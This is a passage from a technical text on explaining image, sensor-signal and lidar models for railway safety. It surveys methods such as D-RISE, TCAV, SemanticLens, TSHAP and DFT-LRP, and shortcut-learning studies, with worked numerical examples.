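where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to it. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 0.6 and 0.2, the two sources get 0.75 and 0.25. Nothing is lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 0.6 and −0.5, the total is 0.1, and the two sources get 6 and −5. Programs therefore use modified rules, often different ones for different layers. The user has to choose these rules instead of a baseline image, and that choice can also change the heatmap.

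### One explanation for each box

The models discussed so far assign one class to a whole image. An obstacle detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. An explanation therefore has to cover why the detector reported a particular person at a particular position. For a train, the position matters as much as the class, because a person on the platform is no reason to brake.

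Explanation methods designed for classifiers don't work well for object detectors. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that LIME and RISE can explain a detected object's class but not its location. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that Grad-CAM highlighted all the objects of similar categories when applied to one person detected by the YOLOv3 network.

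Their alternative, D-RISE, hides random parts of the image as RISE does, but measures something else. For each masked image, it looks for the candidate box most similar to the one that needs explaining. The similarity is a product:

s = overlap × class similarity × objectness

The overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity compares the two sets of class probabilities, and objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object (D-RISE leaves this out if the detector doesn't produce it). D-RISE multiplies the three values, so a candidate with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.36, and a perfectly placed box with the wrong class still gets a low score. D-RISE then adds up the masks, each weighted by its best score, to make a heatmap for the one box being explained.

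With 5,000 masks, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for another detector, Faster R-CNN. The explanations for all boxes in an image use the same runs, so a crowded platform takes little longer than an empty one.

The heatmaps show that detectors often used things outside an object's bounding box, such as ski poles to find skis or a tap to find a sink. To test whether D-RISE could reveal that a model relied on a misleading cue, Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images with a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the model sometimes detected a hydrant where there was none, and the heatmap highlighted the dot. Because they had added the dot themselves, they already knew what to look for in the heatmap.

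A model that outlines objects gives a class to every pixel, and explaining each pixel separately would produce as many heatmaps as there are pixels. An engineer first has to choose a region, such as the stretch of track that the model labelled "rail", and combine the scores of its pixels into one number. The explanation then applies to that region, and a different region could produce a different heatmap.

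### The obstacle that the detector missed

Investigators will most want to understand why a detector missed a person, but unlike a false alarm, this error produces no bounding box to explain.

D-RISE can also help explain why a detector missed an object, because it accepts any box, including one drawn by hand. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a detector missed a backpack, but the heatmap highlighted its straps. They suggest that in such cases the network picked up useful features but lost the object at a later step. If the heatmap highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the features it needed. They add that gradient methods can't explain missed objects this way, because the detector produced no output from which to compute a gradient.

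To find out where detectors lose objects, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, looked inside two of them, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the detectors missed 28.8% and 32.7% of 36,335 objects. A detector of this kind proposes regions, adjusts their edges, classifies them and finally deletes duplicates, and it can lose a person on the track at any of these steps:

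- It never proposes a region that fits the person.
- It proposes a good region and then adjusts the edges badly.
- It mistakes the person for another kind of object.
- It decides that the region is only background.
- It finds the person correctly, but then deletes that box in favour of a more confident one that fits badly.

The most common failure was mistaking objects for background, which accounted for 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's. In these cases the detector had a box in roughly the right place but discarded it. In principle, a gradient method could start from the discarded box, once someone had located it.

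The causes of misses also changed with the setting. In images from robots exploring underground, 83% to 95% of misses were objects mistaken for background. When a robot viewed objects from odd angles, confusion between classes became the main cause. A railway that studied its detector's failures on ordinary photographs could easily fix the wrong component when preparing it for use in tunnels.

These methods need a person who already knows what the detector missed. Nobody knows this during a journey, so researchers have built separate monitors to detect misses. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes a second network that searches a traffic-sign detector's feature maps for signs it overlooked. The network beat two simpler methods on Belgian and German data, including images with simulated fog and rain. *LFA* (2026) trains a monitor on whole frames, labelling a frame as an error if the detector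 missed even one object. Earlier monitors were trained using average precision, which can stay high even when the detector misses a pedestrian. A whole-frame monitor can trigger the system to slow down, but its output doesn't show where the missed object is or why the detector missed it.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) starts from the driving decision instead. It gives the planning software hypothetical objects to find where a real one would matter, then examines those parts of the image more closely. This recovered 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists missed at first, a useful gain that still left more than half of them undetected.

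### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers. They cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mix information between tokens. Attention weights control how much information each token receives from the others. The model already calculates these weights, so they are easy to draw over the image, but the resulting picture may not explain the model's decision.

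An attention weight measures how much of a token the model mixed in, but not how much that token affected the decision. A patch could have a weight of 0.7 and contribute nothing to the decision if later layers don't use its information. After several rounds of mixing, the token for one patch may also contain information from the entire image.

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) challenges the use of attention as a measure of causal importance. The experimenters run PlanT 2.0, a planning transformer, in a driving simulator. They remove one object at a time, measure how the driving changes, and compare this change with the object's attention-based importance. Each removal is exact because PlanT 2.0 reads a list of objects instead of pixels, but for the same reason the result may not carry over to attention between image patches.

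Methods that hide parts of the image work on transformers without modification. A transformer can also run with some tokens left out, so the user may not need to paint over patches. However, a model that never saw incomplete images in training may respond oddly. Grad-CAM works if the user arranges the tokens back into a grid, but this doesn't improve the resolution. For example, Alpamayo 1 has 180 tokens per camera image, slightly fewer than the 196 cells in a 14 × 14 heatmap.

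Relevance propagation needs new rules for attention layers, and researchers have developed these for transformers, according to Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Not all tools support transformers, though. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) had no version of their preferred relevance method for vision transformers and used enlarged spatial maps as an approximation.

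### Concepts

Suppose a model reads a wayside signal correctly and the heatmap highlights the lit lamp. The model may have used the lamp's colour, its position on the post or its brightness. All three are in the same place in the image, so no heatmap can distinguish them. If the model used brightness, it might fail when the sun is behind the signal.

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, addresses this by asking about one concept at a time. To test "red", an engineer collects pictures of red things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. At a chosen layer, a simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, which gives a direction v that stands for "red". TCAV then takes images of the class in question, such as "stop signal", and checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score:

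TCAV score = share of the images for which ∇h(a) · v > 0

Here a is the image's activations at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, up to the class score. If the step would raise the class score in 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. Engineers usually compare the TCAV score with scores for random directions, which can also be high by chance.

As Dreyer and colleagues point out, a classifier shows only that the network encodes a concept, whereas TCAV also tests whether the network uses it. But the TCAV score measures only how often the concept helps, not how much. The concept's direction also depends on the example images. If every picture of a high-visibility vest comes from a worksite, the direction may represent worksites instead of vests.

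TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thought of, while CRAFT searches for concepts automatically. It cuts images of one class into pieces, records the network's activations for each piece, and breaks the activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. It then estimates how much each pattern matters and shows where it appears. CRAFT doesn't name the patterns, so a person has to look at the pieces and decide what they have in common.

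SemanticLens, a method from Dreyer and colleagues, catalogues the entire network. For each neuron, it collects the image pieces that activate it most strongly (30 were enough in their tests). A separate CLIP model, trained on images and text, converts each piece into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists becomes the neuron's entry. Because CLIP also converts words into comparable lists, an engineer can type "watermark" and find the neurons that respond to watermarks. A relevance method then shows which classes the network uses those neurons to predict.

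Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a widely used image network. For the class "ox", they found neurons for horns and rough fur, but also for carts, palm trees and Indian people, because many of the training pictures showed farmers working with oxen. They then generated pictures that contained carts, palm trees or Indian people but no ox. Each alone had little effect, but when all three appeared together, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions in more than half of the pictures. The network also relied partly on background or irrelevant features for all 26 other classes they checked.

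The catalogue can also reveal gaps. The network had no neuron for Angus or Hereford cattle. A railway could search its obstacle detector for "person lying down" in the same way, and collect more pictures if it found no matching neuron. An empty result wouldn't prove that the detector can't recognise such a person, since a network can spread a concept over many neurons, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The names also depend on the CLIP model, which has shortcuts of its own.

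### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face. Researchers use his name for models that rely on shortcuts.

The classic example in images also involves horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did well on horses, but relevance propagation heatmaps showed that the older type of model relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Editing the pictures confirmed the shortcut that the heatmaps had suggested. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

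People can't look through thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically by shape. The horse pictures fell into four groups. One showed a horse and rider, another hurdles and similar equipment, and the other two showed source tags, one on upright pictures and one on wide pictures. Grouping the neural network's heatmaps revealed that it recognised aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding that software had added to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this by eye.

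Those models learned from labelled images. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the same problem in models that learn without labels and then serve as the basis for many others (*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, journal version 2025). One test used chest X-rays from two sources, with every COVID-19 case coming from the more varied one. A classifier built on a medical version of CLIP reached 88.6% accuracy overall, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy patients from the more varied source. There were only 25 such patients, so the exact rate is uncertain. The explanations showed that the underlying model rated X-rays as similar because they had similar writing on them.

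The original CLIP model also relied on text in images. Adding a logo to pictures of trucks lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. After the researchers removed the feature maps that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it.

Their factory example is closer to wheel-tread inspection. They trained a simple model on pictures of sound products to flag anything unusual. The explanations showed that it responded to real defects but also to fine-grained noise all over the image. They then switched to better software for shrinking the pictures, which smoothed out the noise, and the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Slightly blurring the model's input almost removed the problem. A depot could cause the same failure by updating its camera software, even if the model stayed the same, and the original test results would not reveal it.

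### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In many of these cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for or noticed something odd in an image that revealed the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations still help when the engineer has no such clue.

Researchers planted three shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut always appeared with one class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if it predicted that class more than 85% of the time when the shortcut was added to other images, and as healthy if it did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers therefore knew whether each model relied on the shortcut and could check every explanation against that.

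When the tag was in the picture, heatmaps highlighted it for the model that used it, but often for the healthy model too. Adebayo and colleagues scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the healthy model, so an engineer could not have used those heatmaps to tell the two apart. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the heatmap methods revealed it reliably.

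The researchers simulated an unknown shortcut by using only images that didn't contain it. On the hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods gave noticeably different results for the two models. This has limited practical use, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and an engineer normally has no version of the model that hasn't learned the shortcut to compare against.

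TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them by name. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, the model with the shortcut looked normal.

They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The table shows the median answers for the model that relied on a shortcut.

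| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad, a gradient method) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had TCAV and knew about the possible shortcuts rejected the model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It says the field had no agreed way to compare explanations on this task, and proposes one for all types of explanation.

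The aeroplane padding is also a counterexample, since nobody suspected it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by grouping the heatmaps from a whole collection, which included the padded pictures, whereas Adebayo and colleagues deliberately withheld the pictures with the shortcut. SemanticLens also searches a whole collection and lists important neurons that match none of the expected concepts, so that a person can inspect them. The palm trees and watermarks were found this way.

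For the obstacle camera, this favours explaining the entire training set over a few interesting frames. If the developers had staged all their obstacles on one siding with unusually pale ballast, heatmaps for pictures from other lines would never show it, but the training heatmaps that highlight it could form a large group. The engineers could then test the ballast as Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the source tag, by editing it into pictures of empty track and checking whether the model reports an obstacle.

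## Explaining decisions based on sensor signals, lidar and radar

On a sensor signal, a heatmap highlights part of a jagged line, and few people could say what that part represents.

The points monitor might record the motor current a thousand times a second. A current of 6 amps might be normal as the rail starts to move but suspicious halfway through its travel, so a reading is hard to interpret without knowing when in the movement it was taken. Single readings are even less informative in a vibration signal, because a sensor on a wheel bearing records the same values hundreds of times a second whether the bearing is sound or cracked.

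Neighbouring readings also depend on each other, because the current changes very little in a thousandth of a second. If an explanation method replaces one reading with the average of its neighbours, the signal hardly changes and the reading's score is close to zero. If the method replaces the reading with zero instead, it adds a sharp spike, and the score may reflect the model's response to the spike.

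Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can be useless. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, give the example of a model that identifies the frequency of a pure tone. No peak or trough matters more than any other, so the scores spread over the whole signal and don't show the frequency. Mozolewski, in *Beyond Heatmaps*, objects that a heatmap shows where the important part of the signal is, but not what values the signal needed to have there.

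### Windows, channels, frequencies and shapes

The simplest remedy is to score windows of consecutive readings. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a signal into segments for SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than how the boundaries were chosen, and segments of equal length beat most of the purpose-built algorithms. An engineer can therefore start with equal windows and try several sizes before turning to a more complex method.

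The points signal has three natural windows: the starting peak, the steady stretch and the final peak. With only three windows, a program can calculate exact Shapley values by running the model eight times. It first has to find where each window begins and ends, which is hardest when a fault has distorted the signal.

A channel is the signal from one sensor. If a monitor records current, voltage and temperature, scoring each channel shows which one mattered but not when. Scoring every channel at every moment is meant to show both. Ismail and colleagues (2020) tested several attribution methods for this on recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, using artificial signals whose important parts were known. The methods generally didn't reliably find the important channels at the important times, mainly because they didn't separate the importance of a channel from the importance of a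 moment. Results improved substantially when they scored the moments first and then the channels within each moment. Höllig (2025), in *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, still concluded that explanations for signals with several channels need more research.

Windows and channels both divide up the signal as recorded. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) also offered explanations in terms of frequencies and of statistics that describe the whole signal. Frequencies suit rotating machines, and statistics like the average suit slow changes, such as a motor drawing slightly more current every month.

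Another possible unit is the shapelet, a short shape that recurs in the data and helps distinguish the classes. *ShapeX* (2025) finds the segments of a signal that match learned shapelets and calculates a Shapley value for each. To save time, it considers only combinations of segments that are directly or indirectly connected, so the computation for each segment grows in proportion to the number of segments. This shortcut assumes that unconnected segments don't interact, so it could mislead if the points model raised an alarm only when a high starting peak and a late final peak occurred together.

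### Zero, average and healthy baselines

Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, tested the common assumption that zero means "no information". They trained classifiers on 49 two-class datasets and gave every classifier an all-zero signal. If zero carried no information, the predicted probabilities should have been close to 50%, but in 42 of the 49 cases the classifier was more than 95% confident.

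Using an average signal as the baseline causes different problems. If the starting peak comes slightly earlier in some movements of the points than in others, the average of many movements contains a low, wide hump that no motor produces. Vibration recordings usually start at an arbitrary moment, so their peaks and troughs cancel when averaged, and the result is often nearly the same as a zero baseline.

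A recording of a healthy movement is at least a real signal. It should come from the same machine, moving in the same direction in similar weather. Even then, if today's movement took 4 seconds and the healthy one took 3.5, replacing a window of today's signal with the same window from the healthy one can produce a signal with two final peaks, or none. Stretching the healthy recording to 4 seconds avoids this, but also removes the difference in duration, which may be the fault.

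Le Nguyen and Ifrim compared baselines using artificial signals of 200 readings, each flat except for two bursts of a regular wave. They replaced the trained network with a short program that adds the frequencies of the two bursts and outputs "positive" if the total is above 60, so they knew how much each burst mattered. In the table, a similarity of 1 means that the explanation matched the correct one perfectly. The last column shows how confidently the program classified the baseline itself.

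| Baseline | Similarity to the right answer | Confidence about the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | −0.17 | 100% |
| Average of the training signals | 0.71 | 99% |
| Average of the two class averages | 0.65 | 100% |
| Each training signal in turn | 0.91 | 62% |
| Signal at the threshold | 0.91 | 54% |

Le Nguyen and Ifrim conclude that the baseline should lie near the model's decision boundary. Their test partly guarantees this result, because they defined the correct score for each burst as its frequency minus 30 (half the threshold). A baseline with two bursts at 30 matches that definition exactly. A healthy recording lies far from the boundary, but it is the better baseline for showing how today's movement differs from a good one.

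*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting model that can make a prediction from any subset of its inputs, so calculating Shapley values doesn't require choosing substitute values for the omitted inputs. However, the method can't explain an existing model.

### Shapley values for a sliding window

TSHAP, the method from Le Nguyen and Ifrim, slides a window along the signal and treats everything inside it as one part and everything outside it as another. With only two parts, the exact Shapley value is short:

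φ(w) = ½ × [f(x) − f(x without w) + f(only w) − f(baseline)]

Suppose the points model gives today's signal a fault probability of 0.9 and the baseline 0.1. Replacing the window with baseline values lowers the signal's probability to 0.3, a change of 0.6. Keeping only the window and replacing everything else gives 0.6, which is 0.5 above the baseline. The window's score is the average of these two differences, 0.55. TSHAP divides this score evenly among the readings in the window, and each reading's final score is the average of its shares over all the windows that contain it.

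For a signal of 1,000 readings, with a window of 100 that moves 5 readings at a time, the sliding-window method runs the model 364 times for each baseline. The final scores don't add up to the model's output, because the windows overlap and each has its own two-part calculation.

On the artificial signals, TSHAP's similarity to the right answer was 0.91, and it explained all 30 test signals in about 6 seconds. An older method that calculates Shapley values for fixed segments took 534 seconds and reached 0.80. TSHAP found 97.5% of the readings that mattered, but only 48.6% of the readings it marked mattered, because a window that touches a burst also assigns importance to the flat signal beside it. A second version, which merges neighbouring high-scoring windows and scores the merged region, raised that share to 95.2% but found only 78% of the readings that mattered.

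The test signals came from code that Turbé and colleagues published in 2023 with their own evaluation of explanation methods for signals. Le Nguyen and Ifrim cite that evaluation as one of two in which KernelSHAP did poorly on many tasks, but they disagree with how it tested explanations on real data. Turbé and colleagues altered the high-scoring readings and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. Because an alteration can accidentally correct a wrong answer, Le Nguyen and Ifrim instead measured the change in the model's probability, whether or not its original answer was right.

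By that measure, TSHAP had the best average over five real datasets, at 0.213, compared with 0.027 for random scores. On the Wine dataset, however, random scores got 0.154 and TSHAP only 0.059. The test replaced the high-scoring readings with zeros, which the same paper had found to be far from neutral, so some of the measured effect could be the models' response to the zeros.

### Learned masks

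A program can also search for the smallest part of the signal that preserves the model's output. Dynamask, published in 2021, does this by giving every reading in every channel a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the reading, and a value of 0 replaces it with something like the average of nearby readings. In simplified form, the program looks for the mask m that minimises

[f(x) − f(x masked by m)]² + λ × size of m + μ × jumps in m

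The first term penalises any change in the output. The second favours masks that keep few readings, and the third favours masks that keep continuous stretches instead of scattered points. The search uses gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals. The user must choose λ and μ, or fix the mask size in advance, and different choices can give different masks.

Replacing readings with a local average causes a particular problem for railway points. If friction raises the current throughout the steady stretch, the average of nearby readings is just as high as the readings themselves. The mask can then "hide" the whole stretch without removing the evidence of friction, so the explanation would leave out the reason for the alarm. Some later methods learn the replacement values along with the mask, which can avoid the problem, but those values need checking too.

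### Carrying the scores into frequencies

Any signal is a sum of regular waves with different frequencies, and a standard calculation called the Fourier transform finds them. Vielhaben and colleagues use this to explain a model in terms of frequencies without retraining it. They add a step before the model, called a virtual inspection layer, to convert the frequencies back into the original signal. The model receives the same input as before, but an attribution method can continue through the added layer and score the frequencies.

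Their main version, DFT-LRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each score among the things that contributed to it. If cₖₙ is the part of reading n that comes from frequency k, the score for that frequency is

Rₖ = Σₙ (cₖₙ / xₙ) × Rₙ

where xₙ is the reading and Rₙ is its score. If a reading of 2 consists of 1.5 from one wave and 0.5 from another, the first wave gets 75% of that reading's score and the second gets 25%. The scores for all the frequencies add up to the same total as the scores for all the readings.

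Vielhaben and colleagues first tested DFT-LRP on artificial signals in which a network had to detect four particular frequencies. With little noise, DFT-LRP assigned 94% of the positive relevance to the right frequencies, compared with 51% for a plain gradient. With more noise, the figures were 80% and 46%. Integrated gradients did as well as DFT-LRP on this simple network.

They also split each signal into short pieces to try to show both when and at which frequency something mattered. Short pieces locate an event precisely in time but blur its frequency. In the low-noise test, only 36% of the relevance went to the right frequencies when the pieces were a tenth as long as the signal, compared with 80% when they were half as long.

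Showing relevance by frequency also made shortcuts easier to see. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding noise to every "zero" in the training recordings. The network was about 94% accurate on recordings of the same kind, but when they added the noise to other digits, it classified 98% of them as "zero". On the waveform, the only clue was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. When shown by frequency, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

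A network that classified heartbeats with 95.3% accuracy had also learned a shortcut that nobody had planted. In 44.3% of cases, it relied most on the average level of the signal instead of the shape of the beat, which a cardiologist would examine. A points monitor with the same habit could raise false alarms if a replacement current sensor read slightly high. But DFT-LRP handles each channel separately, so it can't show that a model relied on two channels together.

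### A bearing with a known answer

For some faults, engineers can predict from physics which frequency should matter. A ball bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that usually stays still, and balls that roll between them. If the outer ring has a crack, each ball causes a small impact when it rolls over the crack.

Suppose the bearing has 9 balls, the shaft turns 30 times a second, the diameter of a ball is 0.2 times the diameter of the circle on which the ball centres travel, and the contact angle is zero. The balls travel round the bearing at half the shaft speed multiplied by (1 − 0.2), which is 12 times a second. Nine balls therefore hit the crack 9 × 12 = 108 times a second. The general formula is

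f = (n / 2) × shaft speed × (1 − ball diameter / pitch diameter × cos θ) = 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 Hz

where n is the number of balls and θ is the contact angle. For a crack in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus, which gives 162 Hz.

An engineer can calculate the vibration frequencies that a bearing fault produces from the bearing's dimensions and speed, without using the model. If the model reports a crack in the outer ring and the calculated frequency for that fault is 108 Hz, the explanation should highlight 108 Hz and its harmonics, such as 216 and 324 Hz. Engineers have no comparable formula for calculating which pixels should matter in a photograph of a person on the track.

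The fault may not produce a strong peak at 108 Hz in an ordinary spectrum, because each impact makes the metal ring at a much higher frequency. If that frequency is 3,000 Hz, the signal consists of 3,000 Hz bursts that repeat 108 times a second. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of displaying such a fault. With these numbers, the five displays would show the following.

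| View of the signal | What the crack looks like |
|---|---|
| Waveform | Bursts about 9.3 milliseconds apart |
| Spectrum | Peaks 108 Hz apart, clustered around 3,000 Hz |
| Envelope spectrum (the frequencies at which the signal's strength rises and falls) | Peaks at 108 Hz and its harmonics |
| Time and frequency together | Bursts around 3,000 Hz, about 9.3 milliseconds apart |
| Cyclic-spectral | Peaks where 3,000 Hz on one axis meets 108 Hz on the other |

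*CS-SHAP* calculates Shapley values in the last view. It argues that two faults can have the same ringing frequency or the same repetition rate, so an explanation that shows only one of these may not distinguish them.

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, used the envelope spectrum, which engineers use to diagnose bearings by hand. They trained three networks on healthy and artificially damaged bearings at a single speed, then tested them on real damage and at a new speed. They also built a simple rule that reports a fault if enough of the envelope's energy is at the expected frequencies. The table shows the percentage of faults that each method detected.

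| Model | Artificial damage (training data) | Genuine damage | Genuine damage, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 95.6% | 58.1% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 99.3% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected network | 99.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Envelope rule | 81.5% | 75.1% | 84.4% |

The three networks' training results barely differed, but their explanations differed more. For faults with clear symptoms in the envelope spectrum, the convolutional network placed the largest share of its attribution on the expected frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. The networks ranked in the same order when tested on genuine damage. This is encouraging, but with three models the rankings would match by chance one time in six. Even the convolutional network missed over 40% of the faults at the new speed. The envelope rule looks better at that speed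 partly because Decker and colleagues adjusted its threshold for each dataset. It also raised many more false alarms than the convolutional network or the LSTM.

To judge the share of a model's attribution that falls at the right frequencies, an engineer needs to know what share random scores would place there. Real bearings slip a little, so Decker and colleagues accepted anything within 2% of the fault frequency or its first ten harmonics. For the 108 Hz bearing, those bands cover about 285 Hz of the first 1,212 Hz. Random scores spread evenly over that range would place almost a quarter of the attribution in the bands, but less than 1% if they were spread over a spectrum that extends to 32,000 Hz.

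Harmonics can also be ambiguous. In this bearing, 324 Hz is both the third multiple of the outer-ring frequency and the second multiple of the inner-ring frequency, so a high score there can't show which ring the model identified as cracked.

A high score at 108 Hz doesn't prove that the model used that frequency, either. Some methods multiply the gradient by the size of the input, which favours strong peaks, and in a damaged bearing the 108 Hz peak may be one of the strongest in the envelope. The engineer can check by removing that peak, running the model again, and comparing the result with the effect of removing an equally strong peak elsewhere. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) describes a weaker version of this test, in which hiding the features with the highest integrated-gradients scores reduced the classifier's confidence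 more than hiding random ones.

Many outputs have no expected frequency to check an explanation against. In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022), the explanations highlighted the outer-ring frequency for a bearing fault and twice the shaft speed for misalignment, but no specific frequency for a healthy bearing. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) reports the same difficulty for healthy bearings and damaged balls. The physical check therefore works better for alarms than for missed faults, which the model labels as healthy.

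*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that gives a diagnosis and also predicts the fault frequency, which a program can check against the calculated value. The predictions, made from only 1,024 readings, were off by about 6 Hz on average. This is accurate enough to tell 108 Hz from 162 Hz, but not always to tell 108 Hz from 120 Hz, which is a multiple of the shaft speed.

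They then used the gap between the predicted and calculated frequencies to detect wrong diagnoses. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right diagnosis, the wrong one had the larger gap 97.0% of the time on one dataset and 87.1% on another. The network's ordinary confidence score did better, at 98.3% and 96.9%, but the gap still helped to tell right from wrong diagnoses when confidence was high. However, the predicted frequency does not explain the diagnosis. The two outputs come from different branches of the network, so the frequency can be correct even if the diagnosis depended on something else.

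### Rules for points and track circuits

PHAR (Post-hoc Attribution Rules) turns heatmaps into rules that contain actual values. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) start with scores from LIME or SHAP and keep only the readings with the highest scores. Their program then varies those readings at random, runs the model each time, and finds a range for each reading within which the model's answer stays the same. For the points monitor, a rule might be "if the current stays between 5.8 and 7.1 amps from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, then friction", and an engineer can draw that range on the signal and check it.

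Each rule has a coverage, which is the share of test signals that satisfy it, and a confidence, which is the share of those signals to which the model gives the same answer. Confidence therefore measures agreement with the model, which may be wrong.

One of their examples is a single heartbeat from a standard collection of 200. A rule from Anchor, an older method that produces rules directly, has two conditions, a coverage of 20% and a confidence of 90%. The rule from SHAP has 14 conditions, a coverage of 2% and a confidence of 100%. The test set was a quarter of the collection, or 50 heartbeats, so the SHAP rule covers only one heartbeat, presumably the one it was meant to explain. If so, its 100% confidence shows nothing about other heartbeats.

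Mozolewski and colleagues tested the approach on 43 datasets, but long signals made each of the three basic methods too slow for at least a third of the datasets. The median confidence was 94% for rules from SHAP and 87% for both LIME and Anchor. The methods often gave different rules for the same signal. Combining all their conditions produced rules with a median of 42.6 conditions, too many to read easily. A statistical method that keeps only the most useful conditions reduced this to 6, with a median confidence of 94% and a coverage of 12%.

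These rules refer to fixed times, which suits points, where every movement has a definite start, but not bearing vibration, where the tenth reading could fall anywhere between two impacts. Even for points, a motor that starts a tenth of a second late could break a rule when the shape of the signal hasn't changed.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that users can benefit from understanding a neural network's output when maintaining points and track circuits. A track circuit passes a current through the rails and detects a train when its wheels short the circuit. Wet ballast lets some of the current leak away, so either rain or a failing component can weaken the signal. An explanation that highlights the weak signal doesn't show which of the two caused it. If the model also reads rainfall, separate scores for the signal and the rainfall may help the engineer decide whether to send someone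 out.

Signals from real equipment also have gaps and noise. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (2026), a review of 163 studies of rail, road and bridge maintenance, found that researchers rarely check whether explanations remain reliable under those conditions. A simple check for the points monitor would be to add realistic noise to the signal. If the alarm stays the same but the explanation highlights the final peak instead of the starting peak, the engineer has little reason to trust either explanation.

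### Removing points from a lidar scan

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Each pulse that returns gives one point in space. A full scan produces a point cloud, which is a list of these positions, usually with the strength of each reflection. A program can delete a point from the list without putting a grey patch or an average value in its place.

The number of points on an object falls sharply with distance because the beams spread out. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide gets about 87 points at 20 metres, but only 3 or 4 at 100 metres and, on average, less than one at 300 metres. A fast train can need much more than 300 metres to stop.

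The number of points on an object affects the scores from any method that deletes points at random. Deleting half of 87 points leaves a shape that a detector may still recognise as a person, but with only 4 points, losing half leaves almost nothing. Points on a distant person would therefore get much higher scores, mostly because there are so few of them.

OccAM's Laser (Schinagl et al., 2022) works much like D-RISE for camera images, but it deletes random points instead of hiding random parts of a picture. It takes distance into account when choosing which points to delete.

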